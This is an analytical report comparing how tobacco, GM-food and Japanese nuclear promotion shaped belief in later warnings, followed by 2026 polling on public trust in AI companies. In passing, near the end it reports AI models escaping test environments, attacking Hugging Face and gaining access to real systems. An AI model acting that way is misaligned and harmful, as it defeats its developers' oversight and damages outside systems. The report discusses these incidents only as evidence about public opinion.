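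These two cases are well known because they went badly. Hardly anyone studies government reassurance that turns out to be right, so the cases cannot show how often reassurance ends in a loss of trust. They may also make people seem readier to believe warnings than they are. The BSE announcement became a national crisis partly because people stopped buying beef. If they had kept buying it, far fewer researchers would have studied what happened, even though that would have been the clearest example of reassurance weakening a warning.

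## Industry promotion before a warning: tobacco, genetically modified food and Japanese nuclear power

Cigarette promotion comes close to being that missing example. By June 1954, 90% of Americans had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 39% believed it did, and the tobacco companies were campaigning to sustain that doubt. By contrast, when Monsanto advertised GM food in Britain in 1998, opposition to it grew. In Japan, power companies and the government promised for decades that nuclear plants were safe, until the Fukushima accident of 2011. Inquiries into the accident reported that these promises had also discouraged the industry from taking precautions and admitting risks, a harm that surveys of trust cannot detect.

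### Tobacco and the defense of doubt

In 1953, as evidence against smoking mounted, American cigarette makers hired Hill & Knowlton, the country's most influential public relations firm (Brandt, *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, 2007). On January 4, 1954, they published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers," in more than 400 newspapers. The newspapers reached an estimated 43 million Americans, according to *TIRC Announced*, a history in an archive of industry documents. In it, the companies said that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, that they believed their products were "not injurious to health," and that they would pay for research into the question.

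Some of the tobacco companies' own scientists were less confident. A chemist at R.J. Reynolds concluded in 1953 that studies of patients tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Another Reynolds scientist wrote in 1962 that the company had left much of its data on cigarette smoke unpublished, partly because the data concerned cancer-causing compounds. In 1972 a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, described its strategy over nearly twenty years as creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it." This was closer to inoculation than to ordinary promotion, because it let smokers answer the scientists by saying that nobody had proved anything.

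*North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) collects decades of polls. The table shows the percentage of Americans who told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of each disease.

| Gallup survey | Lung cancer | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| January 1954 | 39% | no figure |
| June–July 1957 | 50% | 38% |
| June 1959 | 55% | 34% |
| June 1961 | 50% | 36% |
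| June 1962 | 47% | 32% |
| July 1963 | 53% | 43% |
| March 1964 | 62% | 50% |
| July 1969 | 67% | 57% |
| August 1977 | 81% | 68% |

Belief in both links was slightly lower in 1962 than in 1957, although researchers had published more evidence in between. This included work by Hammond and Horn in 1958, which *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* credits with unsettling Americans' confidence in tobacco. Any effect on belief was brief, because the figure for lung cancer rose to 55% in 1959 and was back at 50% a year later. The lack of an overall increase in these five years is the best evidence that the campaign weakened the effect of the scientists' warnings.

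However, the campaign cannot have created the doubt, which already existed when the campaign had barely begun. In January 1954, 82% of Americans had heard the reports about lung cancer and 70% thought smoking was harmful in some way, but only 39% accepted the link to cancer. Many people smoked and did not want to stop, which gave them a reason to reject the most frightening claim. Everyone who was easy to persuade may also have accepted the link by 1957, in which case belief would have stalled even without the industry's campaign.

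Canada provides a rough comparison because the Frank Statement ran in American newspapers. If it had had a large effect of its own, Americans should have fallen behind Canadians in accepting the link between smoking and lung cancer. Acceptance was almost the same in both countries, rising from about 38% in 1954 to 54% in 1963 in Canada and from 39% to 53% in the United States. But Duch and colleagues note that the two countries have similar media habits, and the industry's arguments could easily have reached Canadians too.

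In January 1964 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General, the US government's leading spokesman on public health, reported that smoking was a hazard serious enough to require action. Belief in a link between smoking and lung cancer rose 9 points between July 1963 and March 1964, after taking more than nine years to rise the previous 14. The report may not explain all of the increase, since belief was already rising between 1962 and 1963, and Gallup's figure had once jumped 11 points in a year and then fallen back. Still, ten years of tobacco industry public relations had not stopped people from accepting the committee's conclusion. The companies had spent those years asking everyone to wait for the research, which may have made it harder for them to dismiss a committee that had reviewed it.

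The tobacco industry still tried to discredit the report. In 1967 an industry representative asked a prominent Washington journalist to publish a prewritten article attacking it under her name, and in 1969 the American Tobacco Company took out an advertisement calling the case against cigarettes "a bum rap." Belief did not pass 80% until the late 1970s. If the campaign was partly responsible, it delayed belief but did not prevent it permanently. The delay was long enough to be deadly for smokers, and even a much shorter one would defeat the purpose of a warning about an AI system that people had to act on within days.

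Philip Morris issued something like a warning decades later, in October 1999, when it acknowledged on its website an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer. In a national poll in 2001, nearly 60% of smokers agreed that cigarette companies still did not believe smoking could cause cancer. They may not have heard about the statement or may have thought it insincere. Philip Morris had given some grounds for doubt by telling the US financial regulator that its website was not a public admission that cigarettes cause illness. By the time of the statement, the company's opinion hardly mattered to what people believed about smoking, since 92% of Americans already accepted the link to lung cancer in September 1999.

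### Monsanto's advertisements in Britain

Monsanto, an American agrochemical company, developed a soya bean that survived the company's weedkiller, Roundup. American farmers began growing it in 1996 and mixed it with ordinary soya, so British shoppers were soon eating it without knowing. Supermarkets agreed in 1997 to say on labels that food containing soya might be genetically modified, but Arthur (1998), in *It's hard to swallow*, thought this came too late because people had wanted a choice from the beginning.

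In the summer of 1998, Monsanto spent £1 million on advertisements in the British press. It wanted to increase acceptance of GM food among the "upper socio-economic segment", according to edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops*. Spinwatch's *Selling a Revolution* describes the advertisements as part of a European campaign aimed at countries where opposition seemed strongest.

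Monsanto went beyond praising its products and said it wanted to encourage a public debate. Monbiot (1998), in *Counter Spun*, called this "a masterpiece of Machiavellian subterfuge." He already opposed the company, so his reaction is weak evidence of how ordinary readers responded. But it is what Friestad and Wright's model of persuasion would predict from someone who had thought hard about Monsanto's motives. It suggests that a promoter gets little credit for openness from people who see it as a tactic.

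Monsanto's own polling showed public support for GM food falling. Stanley Greenberg, a pollster who had advised Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, appears to have written two memos for the company that reached Greenpeace in the autumn of 1998. One described an "on-going collapse of public support." BioWorld reported that the share of people who found GM food unacceptable rose from 38% in October 1997 to 51% in September 1998, while the share who felt extremely negative about it rose from 20% to a third. Farmers Weekly's *Document leak hits Monsanto* (1998) gives the October 1997 figure for "unacceptable" as 35%.

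These figures alone do not show that the advertisements backfired, because they cover a whole year and the campaign lasted one summer. Arthur gives figures for a shorter period, reporting that 44% opposed GM food just before the campaign and 51% did afterwards. If all the numbers come from the same series of polls, opposition rose by about 6 points in the eight months or so before the campaign and by 7 points in the three or four months after it began. The memo also suggests that the decline may have accelerated. The campaign failed to stop the trend and may have made it worse, but a difference of a few points between polls could easily be chance.

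Other events that summer could also have sped up the decline. Four government conservation agencies called for a moratorium on GM crops, and in August the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. The newspaper campaigns against GM food in early 1999, which UK Parliament researchers later reviewed, came too late to affect the September poll. Reuters Events later described a "perfect storm" that would have hurt any company, although Monsanto had also made avoidable mistakes.

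Arthur thought Monsanto's advertisements did harm by drawing people's attention to the GM food already on their shelves. Scholderer and Frewer's materials also made shoppers less likely to choose GM products but didn't change their attitudes, whereas attitudes worsened in Greenberg's polls. One difference is that people might have learned from Monsanto's advertisements that they had been eating GM soya for two years without being asked.

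According to the memos, support for Monsanto's products fell when researchers told focus groups that British food safety agencies had approved the company's seed. Focus groups are small, but the result fits Terwel and colleagues' finding that support from a distrusted organization can backfire. The result also came only two years after the BSE announcement, and Arthur thought BSE was the most likely reason Britons feared eating GM food. An AI company that cites a government's approval may therefore be distrusted because of how that government handled an unrelated issue.

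Monsanto also lost the goodwill of companies it depended on. In late September 1998, interviewers spoke to managers at Tesco, Asda, Marks & Spencer and three other food retailers. The managers resented Monsanto for mishandling the introduction of GM food and leaving them to face the customers, and they were "very open to a moratorium," according to the memo that edie quoted. The following year, the big chains removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. A company can thus lose its market before most of the public turns against it, if retailers expect trouble.

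The British public believed the warnings about GM food and may have overreacted to some of them. Arthur thought GM soya was almost certainly safe to eat and took the possible effects on wildlife more seriously, but most people were worried about eating it. Nobody can say how the public would have responded to a warning from Monsanto, because the company never gave one.

### The safety myth in Japan

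Japan's nuclear industry made much stronger promises than Monsanto and kept making them for far longer. According to *Fukushima's Dueling Museums*, the government and the power companies chose remote, poor towns for their reactors and offered subsidies, well-paid jobs and assurances of complete safety. Many Japanese were deeply wary of anything nuclear after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and promoters seem to have concluded that promising anything less than complete safety would not be enough.

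On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami about 13 meters high cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Yoichi Funabashi, whose foundation organized an independent inquiry, said that assurances of absolute safety had given the public and the government a false sense of security (Powell, *Japan's mistakes*, 2012). People in Japan call the belief in absolute safety the "safety myth."

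The accident alone did not immediately turn the country against nuclear power. An article from the Atomic Energy Society of Japan, written soon afterwards, cites a poll in which support was 10% lower than in 2007, a smaller fall than the article's author had expected. By the summer, most people polled wanted to phase nuclear power out. Part of this shift was probably because people learned how bad the accident was, since the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), did not announce the meltdown until May 24. But the shift also followed months of reassurances from officials and scientists that people found hard to believe.

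*Risk Communication for Radiation Hazards* (Sekiya, 2026), a chapter of a ten-year inquiry into the accident, describes how two professors from Nagasaki University toured Fukushima Prefecture as official advisers and told residents not to worry. They spoke in the village of Iitate on March 25, and within weeks the government decided to evacuate it. At one professor's first lecture, someone had asked whether he was a government "bootlicker." A website used the same word for academics who said people should not overestimate the danger from radiation.

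Distrust spread beyond nuclear engineers to radiation researchers, meteorologists and whole universities. This looks like spillover, but people may have been judging many of these scientists by their own words, because they had also reassured the public. Osamu Sakura, a professor whom Sekiya quotes, blames both. He says the accident discredited experts who had called the plants safe, and that they lost more trust by going on television to say everything was all right. Sekiya's examples show how far the distrust reached but not how many people shared it.

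Even careful statements were misunderstood. The government's chief spokesman, Yukio Edano, said several times that radiation would cause no "immediate" harm to health. He later explained that he had mostly been talking about food and drink, such as milk that would be dangerous to drink for a year but not once or twice. Sekiya thinks the phrase was accurate, given how little anyone knew about the long-term dose. But as the weeks passed, people began to take it to mean that the harm would come later. In the vaccine experiments, admitting uncertainty helped to protect trust, but those participants had not just seen a decades-old promise broken.

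Critics of the government were more persuasive. In April 2011 the education ministry allowed schools to use playgrounds where children might receive up to 20 millisieverts of radiation a year. Toshiso Kosako, a professor advising the Cabinet Office, resigned in protest and said he would not want his own children exposed to this much radiation. In July another professor, Tatsuhiko Kodama, angrily criticized the government before a parliamentary committee. The government later adopted a long-term target of 1 millisievert, and Sekiya considers both men's remarks part of the reason. Kodama had not resigned, so an expert's willingness to criticize the government openly may matter more than an insider's decision to give up a post.

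Sekiya also thinks the stricter target had serious drawbacks, because it prolonged evacuations and led to an enormous decontamination project. Whether the public overreacted depends on how dangerous low doses of radiation are, and experts were insulting each other on Twitter over that question.

The safety myth explains only part of the distrust. A nuclear disaster would have damaged trust in the industry even if it had always been candid about the risks. People also had to understand unfamiliar units and safety limits that kept changing, and a 2002 scandal over facts TEPCO had hidden had already damaged its reputation. The accident broke the industry's earlier promises of safety, which probably increased the distrust, as broken promises did with British beef, but nobody can measure by how much.

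### How a promise of safety discourages warnings

TEPCO's own account of the accident describes a different kind of damage, which began years before anyone lost trust. In its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), TEPCO concedes that acknowledging a need for more measures against severe accidents would have made it very difficult to explain that its existing plants were safe enough. TEPCO (2012) had earlier reported a fear that such measures would increase public anxiety and "add momentum to anti-nuclear movements."

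A company that describes its plant as fairly safe can add a seawall and say that the plant is now safer. But if it has said that the plant is completely safe, adding the seawall suggests that it was wrong. Each visible precaution then hurts the company's public image as well as costing money, so the company has a reason to skip precautions that would otherwise be worth the money.

TEPCO finished one set of measures against severe accidents in 2002 and then largely stopped adding more. That year, after the September 11 attacks, American regulators ordered nuclear plants to prepare for losing large parts of their equipment. The preparations were very similar to what workers had to improvise at Fukushima, such as pumping in water from fire engines and running instruments from temporary batteries. TEPCO concluded that adopting the American measures might have slowed the accident and made it somewhat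 less severe.

The same fear discouraged the company from sharing bad news. Its official assessment put the highest likely tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi at 5.7 meters, but a trial calculation before the accident produced 15.7 meters. According to TEPCO, its staff feared that disclosing studies of the tsunami risk would force an immediate shutdown. People living near the plant therefore received no warning about the risk that they could trust or distrust.

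Officials withheld information during the accident too. The government had a computer system that predicted where radioactive material would spread, but did not publish the results at first, partly because officials feared a panic and worried that the predictions might be wrong. When the public learned about this about two months later, the delay looked like a cover-up.

TEPCO had other reasons to neglect precautions. In its reviews, the company also blames cost, overconfidence, weak technical skills and a habit of relying on the regulator's judgment. Its staff visited American plants without noticing the new measures, so the company could not have been suppressing that lesson to protect its image. A plant owner would also fear lawsuits and shutdowns even if it had never run a publicity campaign. But TEPCO had little to gain from admitting that it had put its image ahead of safety, which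 makes the admission more believable. Funabashi and Kitazawa also attribute the lack of preparation partly to the myth of absolute safety.

The problem seems to have continued after the accident. Japan now has stricter safety rules, and Sekiya argues that officials have begun to treat them as a guarantee that no large release of radiation can happen. For planning purposes, the new regulator assumes that a serious accident would release 100 terabecquerels of cesium-137, while Fukushima released an estimated 15,000. The regulator has said that a larger accident than this is possible, but a former Cabinet Office official told Sekiya that disaster plans and briefings for residents assume almost no release. If that is right, the authorities are again making a promise that good emergency planning would call into question.

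Experiments that show people a warning would not detect this harm, because the researchers make sure everyone receives one. An AI company might delay a report about a dangerous model, or its managers might reject a safeguard because it would alarm customers. Companies that have already said publicly that AI could be dangerous would contradict themselves less by acknowledging a risk. A company whose political group has spent a year calling such fears misinformation is in a position more like TEPCO's.

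### Why the outcomes differed

The history of smoking fits poorly with the trust asymmetry hypothesis. In the 1950s, Americans heard warnings about cancer from independent scientists and reassurance from an industry with an obvious motive, yet most did not accept the warnings. British shoppers and Japanese residents were much more ready to believe bad news about GM food and nuclear power. The most likely reason is that smokers enjoyed cigarettes, and many were addicted, so they welcomed a reason to doubt the warnings. GM soya offered shoppers no benefit they could notice, and they could buy something else.

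If this is right, promotion weakens the effect of warnings mainly among people who want to keep using the product. A campaign for AI could then make a warning less convincing to someone who relies on a chatbot every day, but not to someone who has never used one and lives beside a planned data center. Researchers could test this by comparing heavy users with non-users, as long as they controlled for how much each group already trusted AI.

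The kind of harm probably matters too. Lung cancer develops over decades and many smokers never get it, so the tobacco industry could claim for years that nothing had been proved. The Japanese nuclear industry could not say the same after three reactors melted down. AI promoters could probably dispute a gradual harm, such as a loss of skills among people who rely on AI, for much longer than they could dispute a major cyberattack.

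None of these companies warned the public about its own product in time to prevent the harm. Philip Morris waited until nearly everyone knew of the danger, Monsanto gave no warning, and TEPCO waited until after the accident to explain what it had feared. The polls on smoking are therefore mainly evidence about warnings from independent scientists. The public may judge an AI company differently if it warns early about the technology it promotes.

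## What surveys show about trust in AI companies and belief in their warnings

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, but most also share fears that some of those leaders have voiced. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. People seem to distrust the promoters rather than disbelieve the warning. But the polls can't show that campaigns promoting AI's benefits caused the distrust, or that the companies' warnings caused the fear.

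### Distrusting the leaders and sharing their fear

In the Quinnipiac poll of Americans, 45% had no trust at all in AI leaders and only 3% had a lot. Since 74% had little or no trust and 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% of respondents must have held both views. Distrust of the leaders evidently did not make these people dismiss the danger.

Some of the low trust may even come from believing the companies' warnings, because someone who takes them literally has a good reason to distrust companies that keep building the technology. The overall percentages don't show whether people who trust the leaders are more or less worried than people who don't.

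A Politico poll covered the warnings more directly. Public First, a London research firm unrelated to the American political network of the same name, interviewed 2,064 adults on September 13–15, days after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. About half thought AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

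The remaining quarter or so of the public gave neither answer, so the 26% figure doesn't mean that everyone else considers the leaders sincere. People can also consider a speaker sincere without believing the speaker is right, as the experiment with the mayoral candidate showed.

The poll also suggests that some people's fear of AI does not depend on trusting the leaders. About 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but only about half thought the leaders meant what they said, so at least one person in eight saw a risk but did not say the leaders were sincere.

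The 26% who think fear sells matter most for future warnings because, as the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed, they have little reason to believe a company's warning. An AI company may therefore struggle to persuade about a quarter of the public. But the survey question was about the end of humanity, and the same people might be more willing to believe a company that warned of a flaw in its software.

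Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concludes that the public is mostly "buying what AI leaders are saying," partly because 48% of respondents in the Politico poll wanted to pause development. Their support for a pause is weak evidence for this, because the answer they chose described AI as already "good enough," which would also appeal to someone who saw no need for better AI.

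Other polls that fall found similar worries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most people feared AI models would act on their own to harm humans, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) described a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. In that poll, 55% thought slowing development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten people said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

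People who believe in a danger but distrust the companies would probably want someone else to check the companies' work, and 86% in the Quinnipiac poll supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. People don't necessarily trust the government to do the checking well, since 67% in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

### How the question changes the answer

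Estimates of how many Americans fear an AI catastrophe range from 27% to 77%. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found 61% (The Star, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). A YouGov survey for Yahoo News found 53% (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026), and a later YouGov survey found 77%. A poll for the magazine The Argument found 27% (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

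| Survey | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI could threaten civilization | 61% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov, December 2025 | They are concerned that AI could threaten humanity | 77% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 (registered voters) | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
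| Politico, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | They are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Much of the variation probably comes from how the questions were worded. The two highest figures come from questions about concern, and the lowest from a question about what is likely to happen. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably be very concerned about it but would not call it likely. No two of these surveys asked the same question before and after September 2026, so the table can't show whether that month's warnings made people more afraid.

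The 2023 figure shows that fear of AI was already widespread two years before Leading the Future launched. Some of that fear may have little to do with any company. A truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about the AP-NORC poll brought up the film *The Terminator*. Someone like him might tell a pollster that AI is dangerous whether or not he believed the latest warning from an AI executive.

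The fear may also be shallow. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and almost none of those who thought extinction was likely did so. In the Yahoo survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People can agree that AI might destroy humanity without changing what they do, much as many Britons went on eating beef in 1996, but a company warning of an urgent danger would need them to act on the warning.

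### What people think the companies want

Many people see several motives in AI companies at once. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults what uses of AI they thought AI companies were trying to encourage. Seventy-eight percent said replacing human workers, the same share said giving the companies more power, and 71% said making scientific and medical advances. At least 49% must therefore have thought the companies wanted both more power for themselves and scientific and medical advances.

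AI companies' reputation is more complicated than a single trust score suggests. It fits Terwel's finding that companies kept more trust when they admitted a commercial motive, and it suggests which promises a campaign could make credibly. In early 2026, 57% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% expected a negative one, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That summer, only 12% expected a positive effect on jobs, while 58% expected a negative one. Promoters who advertise data centers as a source of jobs contradict what most people believe.

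Many people also expect both large benefits and serious harm from AI. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21% must have agreed with both. These figures show that hearing about cures doesn't necessarily stop people from expecting harm, though they don't refute the affect heuristic.

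Warning about AI has not obviously made executives more trusted. *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (Lahiri, 2026) reports on a CNBC/Generation Lab poll that asked 1,088 young people whether they trusted nine industry leaders to act responsibly. Majorities distrusted all nine. Only 24% trusted Dario Amodei, who has warned about AI more than most, according to TechSpot. Elon Musk was trusted by 30% and Mark Zuckerberg by 29%.

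The comparison is somewhat unfair to Amodei, because the shares who trusted and distrusted him add up to nearly 100%, so people who had never heard of him probably had to guess. The poll also came out before September, when he called for AI companies to slow down together. Still, nothing in the poll suggests that young people saw him as an exception to the industry.

Seeming honest may matter more to public trust than knowing a lot about AI. Fortune (2025) reported that a survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, found people trusted "someone like me" about twice as much as a chief executive or government leader to tell the truth about AI. An ordinary person rarely knows more than a chief executive about how an AI system works, but has less reason to lie about it.

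### AI scientists and other scientists

If distrust spreads from companies to independent experts, researchers who study AI are the most likely to be affected. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using national surveys of about 1,500 to 1,700 American adults. People rated each group on 13 qualities from 1 to 5, with higher scores being more favorable.

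| Quality | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Respondents rated AI scientists 0.26 points lower than scientists in general on competence and 0.59 points lower on trustworthiness. People mostly accept that AI scientists know what they are doing, but are less sure of their honesty and more worried about what their work will lead to. An AI scientist who gives a warning therefore starts with a lower rating on trustworthiness, the part of source credibility that promotion is most likely to damage.

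The survey questions covered AI scientists as one group, without separating those who work for companies from those at universities. The industry's reputation may therefore be reducing trust in critics such as Yoshua Bengio, or people may dislike the whole field.

Distrust of AI scientists did not appear to spread to scientists in general. The average trustworthiness score for scientists in general was 3.60 in 2024 and 3.56 in 2025, and their overall rating did not change significantly. But opinions of AI scientists didn't change significantly either, so there was no new loss of trust that could have spread. The last survey also took place in February 2025, six months before Leading the Future launched, so it provides a useful baseline but can't show the campaigns' effects.

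AI scientists had one advantage in that their ratings were less politically divided. Liberals rated them only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. In 2025, at least, a warning from an AI scientist could still be credible to both liberals and conservatives. The gap may since have grown. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026.

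That difference might reflect President Trump's description of AI fears as a hoax. But in the Politico poll from the same month, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Harris voters, and the two groups were equally likely to think it almost certain. If Trump's message had an effect, it seems to have made his supporters less alarmed without convincing most of them that the danger was imaginary.

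### Opinion outside the United States

Europeans seem somewhat more hopeful about AI than Americans. In a Verian survey for the European Commission, described by Lahiri, 55% expected AI to have a positive effect on daily life over the next 20 years and 35% expected a negative one. Yet 66% thought it would destroy more jobs than it created, and 84% said AI and robots needed careful management. More than 60% did not feel informed about the risks of using AI in scientific research, so Europeans who hear a warning about those risks might be less likely than Americans to have fixed opinions already.

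International opinion of AI was improving as recently as 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites surveys in which the share of people who thought the benefits of AI products outweighed the drawbacks rose from 55% to 59% in a year. It also reports a Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. People may trust the EU more because it has the strictest AI law of the three, or just because they prefer the EU in general.

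These surveys covered AI and its regulators, but not whether people thought AI companies were honest in their warnings. Low trust in AI leaders combined with widespread fear of extinction is therefore mainly an American finding.

### Trends while the campaigns ran

Americans' opinion of AI mostly worsened as the campaigns grew. Pew has the longest series of surveys, and Lahiri reported its results. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) cover the period just before and after the campaigns began. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) tracked anger about AI.

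| What people said | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 37% (2021) | 52% (2026) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| They trust businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
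| They are angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) |
| They oppose new data centers in their area (Annenberg) | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| AI will have a negative impact on the US (Annenberg) | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |

The campaigns did not make AI popular, though it might have become more unpopular without them. In Gallup's surveys, attitudes toward AI improved between 2023 and 2025 and then returned to about their 2023 level. Trust in businesses also fell recently but remained higher than in 2023 and 2024.

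September's warnings had little visible effect on these general opinions. Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm hardly moved between March and September. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, the AP-NORC poll found 64% on a slightly different question. Either people already believed what the warnings said, or these questions are too general to register a change.

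Annenberg's results are the most informative because it interviewed mostly the same people twice. Among the 1,241 who answered both times, opposition to local data centers rose by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1). It rose among Republicans (from 39% to 54% in the full sample) and among heavy users of AI (from 48% to 60%). Because opposition grew without a significant change in people's expectations of AI's effect on the country, the defeats of data centers at the polls in November are poor evidence that voters believed warnings about AI.

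Survey results are mixed on whether people who rely on AI might be harder to warn about it, as the history of smoking suggested. In the Annenberg survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. But in the Rutgers survey, daily users were almost as likely to be worried about AI as Americans overall (48%, compared with half). Many daily users are openly uneasy about AI, unlike smokers in the 1950s about cigarettes.

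Some people may be using AI less. Among Annenberg's respondents, the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. These changes are larger than chance would usually produce. Students on summer vacation could explain part of the drop, but daily use also fell among people over 65. Some of the drop could be overreaction, but Annenberg did not ask people why they had stopped. Over a longer period, chatbot use has risen substantially, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

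### Why the polls cannot identify a cause

None of these polls measured who had seen a campaign. Their national averages combine voters in Manhattan, where super PACs spent heavily on one primary, with people who never saw an ad. Splitting the results by state would not help much because the samples would be too small. Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, where Build American AI began its data center campaign, have about 6% of the US population, so a survey of Annenberg's size would include only about 80 people from the three states, with a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 14 points.

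Asking people whether they remember the ads would cost little, but the results could be misleading. People who already dislike AI may be more likely to notice an ad praising it and to remember who paid for it. Pollsters would then find that people who recalled the campaign trusted AI companies less, even if the campaign had changed nobody's mind.

Opposition may also have caused the campaigns. Build American AI announced its data center campaign in August 2026, after Annenberg finished its second round of interviews on July 19, so the campaign cannot have caused the rise in opposition that Annenberg found, though it may well have been a response to that rise. Weeks after the announcement, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described AI labs as "in full panic" about public dislike of AI and unsure how to demonstrate its benefits. If companies advertise most when they are least popular, heavy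 advertising and low trust will occur together even if the advertising works.

The order of the messages also makes the cause of Americans' distrust unclear. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* argues that AI companies spent years warning of catastrophe and lost jobs before they tried to win the public over. Public Citizen campaigns against corporate power, but the order it describes is hard to dispute. Many Americans heard warnings, then promotion, then more warnings, so their distrust in September 2026 could come from the promotion, the first warnings or the contradiction between the two.

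Other things changed at the same time. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that followed a series of job cuts at technology companies found that half of Americans feared AI could put someone in their household out of work (The Star, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026). AI agents had escaped their developers' control. Walter and colleagues also note that news coverage of AI was already growing more negative before the campaigns began.

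Job fears could help explain why trust in businesses' use of AI fell much more among young adults than among the public as a whole in Gallup's survey. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%, while the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. Young people starting their careers have an obvious reason to resent companies that promise to automate office work, whether or not they have seen a political ad about AI.

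## AI message tests and the public warnings of 2026

Unlike national polls, tests of particular messages can show which words change people's minds. The few tests about AI suggest that people find an account of a real failure more persuasive than an executive's prediction, and that bad news about AI affects more of their opinions than good news does. None of the tests showed people a promoter's campaign before a warning. Some further evidence comes from two real warnings in 2026, one from Anthropic about its own product and one from a researcher who had just quit the company.

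### Executives' predictions and a real incident

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants used dials to rate scripts about AI as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script argued that people should worry about a catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

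Between the rounds, more details emerged about how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The researchers replaced the three executives with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

The incident is the most obvious explanation for the change, but the researchers also altered other parts of the script. They added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and they replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. The groups were small, and Engagious' summary includes no sample sizes or scores. A proper comparison would randomly assign people to hear about either the executives or the incident, with everything else the same.

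Even if the incident did make the difference, people may still listen to what AI companies tell them. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. A company has an obvious motive to predict that its products will be enormously powerful, but less motive to invent an embarrassing security failure, so people may believe its admissions more readily than its predictions.

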